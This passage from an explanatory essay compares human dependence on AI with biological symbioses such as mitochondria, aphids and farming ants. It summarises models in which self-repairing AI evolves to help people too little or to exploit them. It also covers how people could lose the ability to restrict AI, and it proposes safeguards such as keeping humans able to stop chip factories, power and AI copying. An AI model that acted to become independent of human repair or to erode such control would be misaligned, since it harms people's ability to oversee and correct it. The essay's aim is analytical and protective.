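This changes when a shared failure, such as a fault in their common software, threatens every copy in a family at once. If people repair only the helpful copies, and the AI cannot repair itself, a family with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure. Helping people then works like insurance. When people identify the helpful copies perfectly and give them no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

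p/c − (1 − p) × R

where p is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, c is the fraction of its resources that a copy spends on helping, and R is the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. The share cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent of resources. If the AI cannot restore itself, selection favours helpful behaviour 20 per cent of the time. If its ability to restore itself (R) is 0.1, this falls to about 10 per cent, and at about 0.2 it falls to zero. The AI could therefore rely on people for most of its recovery even though selection would no longer favour helping them.

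Human mistakes also weaken the incentive. With the same numbers and an AI that cannot restore itself, selection favours helpful behaviour only if people treat copies correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits. In the model, people who don't check can have more descendants than those who do, until nobody checks.

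An AI that helps people may still help too little for them to survive. In this model, an AI that cannot restore itself cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population repairs fewer systems and the AI declines too. If the AI can restore itself and grows quickly enough, the outcome may depend on chance. In 52 per cent of one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations.

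Lo and Zhao also examine whether people would keep the ability to manage without AI, which they need to restrict it. They assume that independence reduces the number of offspring a person has and helps only when AI fails. Selection then favours a share of independence equal to the chance of such a failure in a human generation divided by the fraction of offspring lost. If independence reduces offspring by 30 per cent, a 6 per cent chance of failure would maintain a share of 20 per cent, and a 1.5 per cent chance only 5 per cent. More reliable AI would therefore leave people less able to control it. This matches the result in *The enrichment paradox* that outages preserve skill.

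### What the two models take for granted

The models differ on whether an AI that depends on people will benefit them. In Mohseni's model, an AI that needs people enough will give them something in return for their help, provided its bargaining power is not too great. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI can depend on people completely and still not evolve to benefit them, because the outcome depends on whether people reserve their help for the systems that deserve it. Both results fit the biological evidence that being needed does little to protect a partner that cannot withhold anything.

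Lo and Zhao give reasons why AI might become more independent. Selection favours AI that invests in self-repair once self-repair protects it better than helping people does, and a growing number of AI systems may have to share a limited supply of human help. But they assume how productive that investment is. They also assume that AI activity which does not help people harms them, and that people inherit their habits of checking AI or managing without it. A government could change both habits within a generation by paying inspectors or requiring training.

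Chakraborty (2026) presents a more optimistic model in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In this model, people and AI can coexist stably when each supplies what the other needs and institutions govern the relationship. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination or lock-in. The model assumes both the mutual need and the governance, so it cannot show whether either would last.

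Evolution may also be too slow to determine the outcome. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, Lo and Zhao found that AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the behaviour that selection favoured. That would take 150 to 550 years if a generation lasts three months, the shortest period in their model for today's systems. Cotra's ten years would allow only 40 such generations. Unless AI generations become much shorter, the decisions of developers and governments would matter more in those ten years than natural selection among AI systems.

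## The cases compared: what makes dependence reversible or permanent

Natural selection among AI systems may be too slow to matter much in the next ten years, but some biologists think that people and AI could eventually fuse into a single evolving unit, much as two microbes once formed the first complex cell. If they are right, mitochondria are a direct precedent for our relationship with AI. Otherwise the comparison is looser, though the biology can still suggest which conditions make dependence hard to undo.

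### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Biologists call such a fusion a transition in individuality. Genes joined to form chromosomes, cells to form bodies and insects to form colonies, and natural selection then began to act on each new whole. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether the growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to another such transition. They imagine an AI system that spreads through society and takes part in communication and decisions. It would not reproduce, but it would probably modify its own code in response to its surroundings.

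The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible outcome in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. The institute calls the idea speculative but lists some early signs. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and they may find it increasingly hard to manage without it. Hochberg says in the same release that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in earlier transitions the parts often lost their autonomy but formed more stable wholes. That may not reassure people who want to keep their autonomy. Rainey and Hochberg hope that studying past transitions will help people steer this one and keep their agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*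 (2025).

Two partners do not become one individual just by needing each other. Natural selection can act on pairs only if the pairs differ, some produce more new pairs than others, and new pairs resemble the ones they came from.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how an outside rule can create these conditions. Researchers put two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and one green, together in 60 small wells, making 60 communities. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, both strains persisted. Neither strain needed the other, but the researchers' rule made whole communities reproduce,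 so selection could act on the communities as units.

Rainey argues that a law could do the same for people and AI. It would require everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy its contents onto their children's devices. Suppose half the families in a town use one AI system and half use another, and families with the first raise three times as many children. If children inherit their parents' system, three-quarters of the next generation will have the first one, and selection will have acted on people and AI together. But if a company gives everybody the same new model every few months, it doesn't matter which system the parents used.

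Today's AI is much closer to the second case. Parents pass on phones, apps and subscriptions, which Rainey counts as a partial form of inheritance, but a few companies supply the models behind them and update those models centrally.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out three routes by which AI might become part of a new individual.

1. AI persists and changes without reproducing. Companies retrain it, and it alters the conditions in which people live and have children.
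2. AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with people as two species might.
3. Children receive AI systems derived from those of their parents, so that AI becomes part of human inheritance.

Only the second and third routes produce human–AI pairs that reproduce. The first route covers today's large language models and the system that Rainey and Hochberg had imagined a year earlier. This route could encourage a transition, but Rainey's later paper concludes that it falls largely short of one because the pair does not reproduce.

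Companies might meet the requirement sooner than families. They vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, somebody could copy that system into a new company. The new company would recruit its own staff and resemble the first. Competition might then favour the companies that produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects that these companies would select and keep people who complied with the system.

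Creating AI would not necessarily put people in charge of such a union. Rainey warns that they could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict this.

Other researchers doubt that even human societies have become individuals in this sense. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, finds little evidence that people have become simpler as their societies grew more integrated, although the parts of new individuals usually become simpler. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, builds on another of McShea's arguments. Selection can favour things that last longer, grow larger or leave more offspring. Only selection for leaving more offspring produces the complex adaptations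 of a fully integrated individual, and societies probably evolve mainly through the other two kinds.

The same is true of most firms and states, but differences in survival and growth are enough to eliminate those that refuse to use AI. Dependence can therefore become permanent without a merger, as it has for farming ants and their fungi, which are still separate organisms. Shi (2026) makes a similar point about minds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*: a navigation system can become indispensable to its user while remaining an external aid.

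### What takes the place of genes

In the looser comparison, human abilities are stored in skills, written records, training programmes and equipment instead of DNA. An organisation can lose some of these and keep others, as the US nuclear weapons agency did with Fogbank.

Schooling is the nearest equivalent to vertical transmission. If every generation learns to write and program with AI from the start, nobody finds out how well they would have managed without it, and schools may stop teaching people to work without it. Fisher and colleagues, who found that hosts tend to depend more on inherited bacteria, also tested whether hosts depend more on bacteria that live inside their cells. The estimates were higher for those bacteria, but the difference was not significant. It is therefore unclear whether an AI implant would create more dependence than a laptop that every child uses from the age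 of five.

Competition between firms and between states takes the place of natural selection. Rainey compares a society that spreads and replaces another, without producing new societies like itself, to the grey squirrels that replaced red ones in parts of Britain. Firms can also copy a successful rival, so dependence may spread through an industry much faster than a gene spreads through a species.

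People, unlike aphids, can write down what they know, learn from strangers, notice that an ability is disappearing and agree to preserve it. McShea adds that people specialise mostly through behaviour, which is usually reversible. Unlike an adult worker bee, which cannot become a queen, an accountant can retrain as a nurse.

These advantages have limits. Nobody had recorded the impurity that Fogbank needed, and the agency neglected its own precautions. Human abilities can also disappear within a working lifetime, so the speed of loss in insects is little help in estimating how long people have to act.

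### The cases side by side

In this table, managing without a partner means living or working without any substitute supplier. Changing suppliers does not count.

| Who depended on what | What they lost | How long it took | Substitute | Has anyone managed without? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria on their host cell | Most of their genes, some of which moved to the nucleus | Up to 2 billion years | None known | No |
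| Complex cells on mitochondria | The ability to live without them | Unknown | Genes from bacteria | Yes, *Monocercomonoides* and its relatives |
| Malaria parasites on their plastid | Any other source of one compound, in the blood stage | Unknown | The compound itself, in a laboratory | No |
| Aphids on *Buchnera* | Normal reproduction without the bacteria | Up to 150 million years | Other microbes, in a few groups | Not clearly, though some leafhoppers may have dropped similar partners |
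| Farming ants on their fungus | Two enzymes for recycling arginine, and other genes | Perhaps less than 13 million years for the enzymes | Other fungi; prey for the arginine | None known |
| Laboratory amoebae on bacteria | Survival without the bacteria | 18 months or less | None found | No |
| *Asobara* wasps on *Wolbachia* | Egg production without the bacteria | Unknown | None found | No |
| *Paramecium* on algae | Growth without algae, in three of five strains | Unknown, possibly decades | Not tested | Yes, the other two strains |
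| Plants on root fungi | In many that left, the genes for taking the fungi back | Unknown | Other partners, prey or specialised roots | Yes, several lineages |
| *Leptopilina* wasps on their hosts' fat | Apparently the ability to make fat, but most families tested still had it | Not applicable | Their own fat production | Yes, when they grew up in lean hosts |
| Doctors on AI in colonoscopy | Possibly some skill at finding growths | About three months | Their own skill | Yes, in Norway, with no clear lasting loss |
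| US weapons agency on the original makers of Fogbank | Staff, the main plant and part of the knowledge | About 10 years | Another material | Yes, after about eight years |
| Pentagon on Claude | Nobody measured a loss | Not applicable | Other AI models | No, it changed supplier |

Researchers often study a case because it is striking or easy to work with, and lineages that died out are missing from the table. The table therefore cannot show how often dependence becomes permanent, but it can be used to compare the conditions under which it did.

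### Whether the ability survives, and who still has it

Most of those that regained an ability had kept a working version or could get one from elsewhere. The fat-making wasps had never lost theirs. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes from bacteria, and some yeasts regained the genes for using a sugar by acquiring them from other yeasts. The weapons agency worked from old records. Several independent cases therefore support access to a working version as a condition for regaining an ability.

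An ability that survives elsewhere helps only if those who lost it can acquire it. Many free-living bacteria have genes that *Buchnera* lost, but *Buchnera* cannot take them up. Similarly, a manual is of little use if nobody can follow it. Organisations that keep instructions, recordings and equipment should also test them by asking newcomers to do the whole job using nothing else. Such a test might have revealed the problem with Fogbank while some of its makers were still available to help.

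Recovery should also be easier if only some members of a group have lost the ability. Minter and colleagues found that two of their five *Paramecium* strains could still grow without algae. If algae vanished from a pond that contained all five, those two might survive and multiply.

People can spread a skill without having descendants. Suppose that 50 of a country's 1,000 specialists keep practising without AI, and that everyone who has the skill can retrain four colleagues a year. After one year 250 people would have it, and all 1,000 would before the end of the second. If nobody had kept the skill, the first teachers would have to work it out from records.

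The direct evidence is limited to one comparison of five pairings, and nobody has tested such a mixed population. It still makes sense to protect the last people who have a skill. Governments and professions could pay a minority to keep practising and teaching it without AI, preferably in several places so that the skill would survive a single closure or budget cut.

### Changing suppliers and giving up the function

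Changing suppliers does not remove the need for the function they provide, as with the aphids that replaced *Buchnera* and the Pentagon when it dropped Claude.

Several cases show that a partner can be replaced, but replacement can be rare. *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of insect partnerships, lists only two documented replacements for *Buchnera*: the yeast-like fungus, which can make a wider range of substances than *Buchnera*, and a bacterium called *Skilesia alterna*. Organisations usually have more choice, as long as several companies sell similar AI systems.

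A newcomer may do better if it can take over something from its predecessors. *Serial horizontal transfer of vitamin-biosynthetic genes* reports that genes for making vitamins, passed between species, helped new bacteria establish themselves in aphids. The AI equivalent would be keeping data, instructions and test cases in a form that a new supplier can use. Customers can also negotiate a notice period and test a second system on real work.

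The second system should do the whole job from time to time. Otherwise both systems may become indispensable, as both bacteria did in cedar aphids.

If every AI supplier stopped at once, an organisation would need its own way of doing the work AI had done. *Monocercomonoides* and plants with cluster roots have their own ways of doing what their ancestors relied on a partner to do.

Sometimes it is easier to remove the need for a lost ability than to restore it. Some leafhoppers may have been able to drop their bacteria because they switched to a richer diet, and the US military solved a supply problem with the B61 bomb by changing an outdated requirement. If a tax form becomes so complicated that people need AI to complete it, the government could simplify the form instead of teaching everyone to fill it in. Dependence on a function has ended in several cases, nearly all of which involved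 another way to do the job or less need for it.

### How much else has changed around the partner

Aphids need *Buchnera* for more than nutrients, because much of their biology has adapted to it. Bennett and Moran report that developing aphids set aside cells to house *Buchnera* before the bacteria arrive. Aphids have also lost many genes for fighting the broad group of bacteria that includes *Buchnera*. These losses may have made the partnership easier to establish, but they seem to have left aphids more vulnerable to infection.

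Once a host has changed in this way, it may be unable to leave even if the partner becomes less useful. Wasps whose ovaries have adjusted to *Wolbachia* and Jeon's amoebae appear to be in this position, although biologists do not know exactly what changed in the amoebae. Chomicki and colleagues support this with a wider comparison, in which they found evidence that weakly dependent partners return to independence more often.

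A hospital that adopts AI to read scans might then book twice as many patients, stop employing radiologists at night and promise results within an hour. If the AI failed, the remaining radiologists could be unable to cope even if they were as skilled as ever. Retraining them would not help, because the hospital would need more staff and a different timetable.

An organisation can limit the risk of permanent dependence by keeping a list of everything it changes because of AI, including staffing, deadlines and prices. It can also work without AI for long enough that rare tasks come up.

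### Competition and control

An organism that can live alone may still lose to others that do it better. Among these biological cases, the only direct evidence comes from algae that escaped from inside a predator and lost out to free-living algae. Competition may also keep ants farming, but nobody has measured its effect. The programmers who refused to work without AI show how unattractive unaided work can become, but the study did not test whether competitors would have overtaken them if they had worked without it.

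A rule that applies to all competitors can reduce the competitive pressure. Suppose an accounting firm has its staff work without AI one day in twenty, and they get half as much done that day. The firm loses 2.5 per cent of its output, and rivals that use AI every day can undercut it. If a regulator requires the same of every firm, they all lose a similar share of output.

Such a rule also cannot reduce the firm's output by more than 5 per cent, however good AI becomes, because staff spend only 5 per cent of their time on practice. This limit holds only while output depends on the staff's time. One day in twenty may also be too little practice for some skills. Aviation regulators already set minimum amounts of practice for pilots. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on a rule and check that the others followed it.

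Control over supply does not prevent dependence, as cells with mitochondria and some strains of *Paramecium* show, but a partner that can withhold something has more influence over the terms of the exchange.

How fast each partner changes may also matter. In Lynch and colleagues' mathematical model, symbionts are more likely to evolve to exploit their host if they mutate faster or have shorter generations. AI companies release new models several times a year, while governments can take years to pass a law. The comparison is loose because AI companies choose most of the changes to their models, whereas mutations are random.

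Customers can protect themselves against a supplier by keeping a model they can run on their own computers, although the government might still ban its use. For society, control means being able to decide how many AI systems exist and what they may do. Society can maintain this control by keeping people in charge of chip factories, power supplies and the copying of AI systems, and by ensuring they can stop any of these without an AI system's cooperation.
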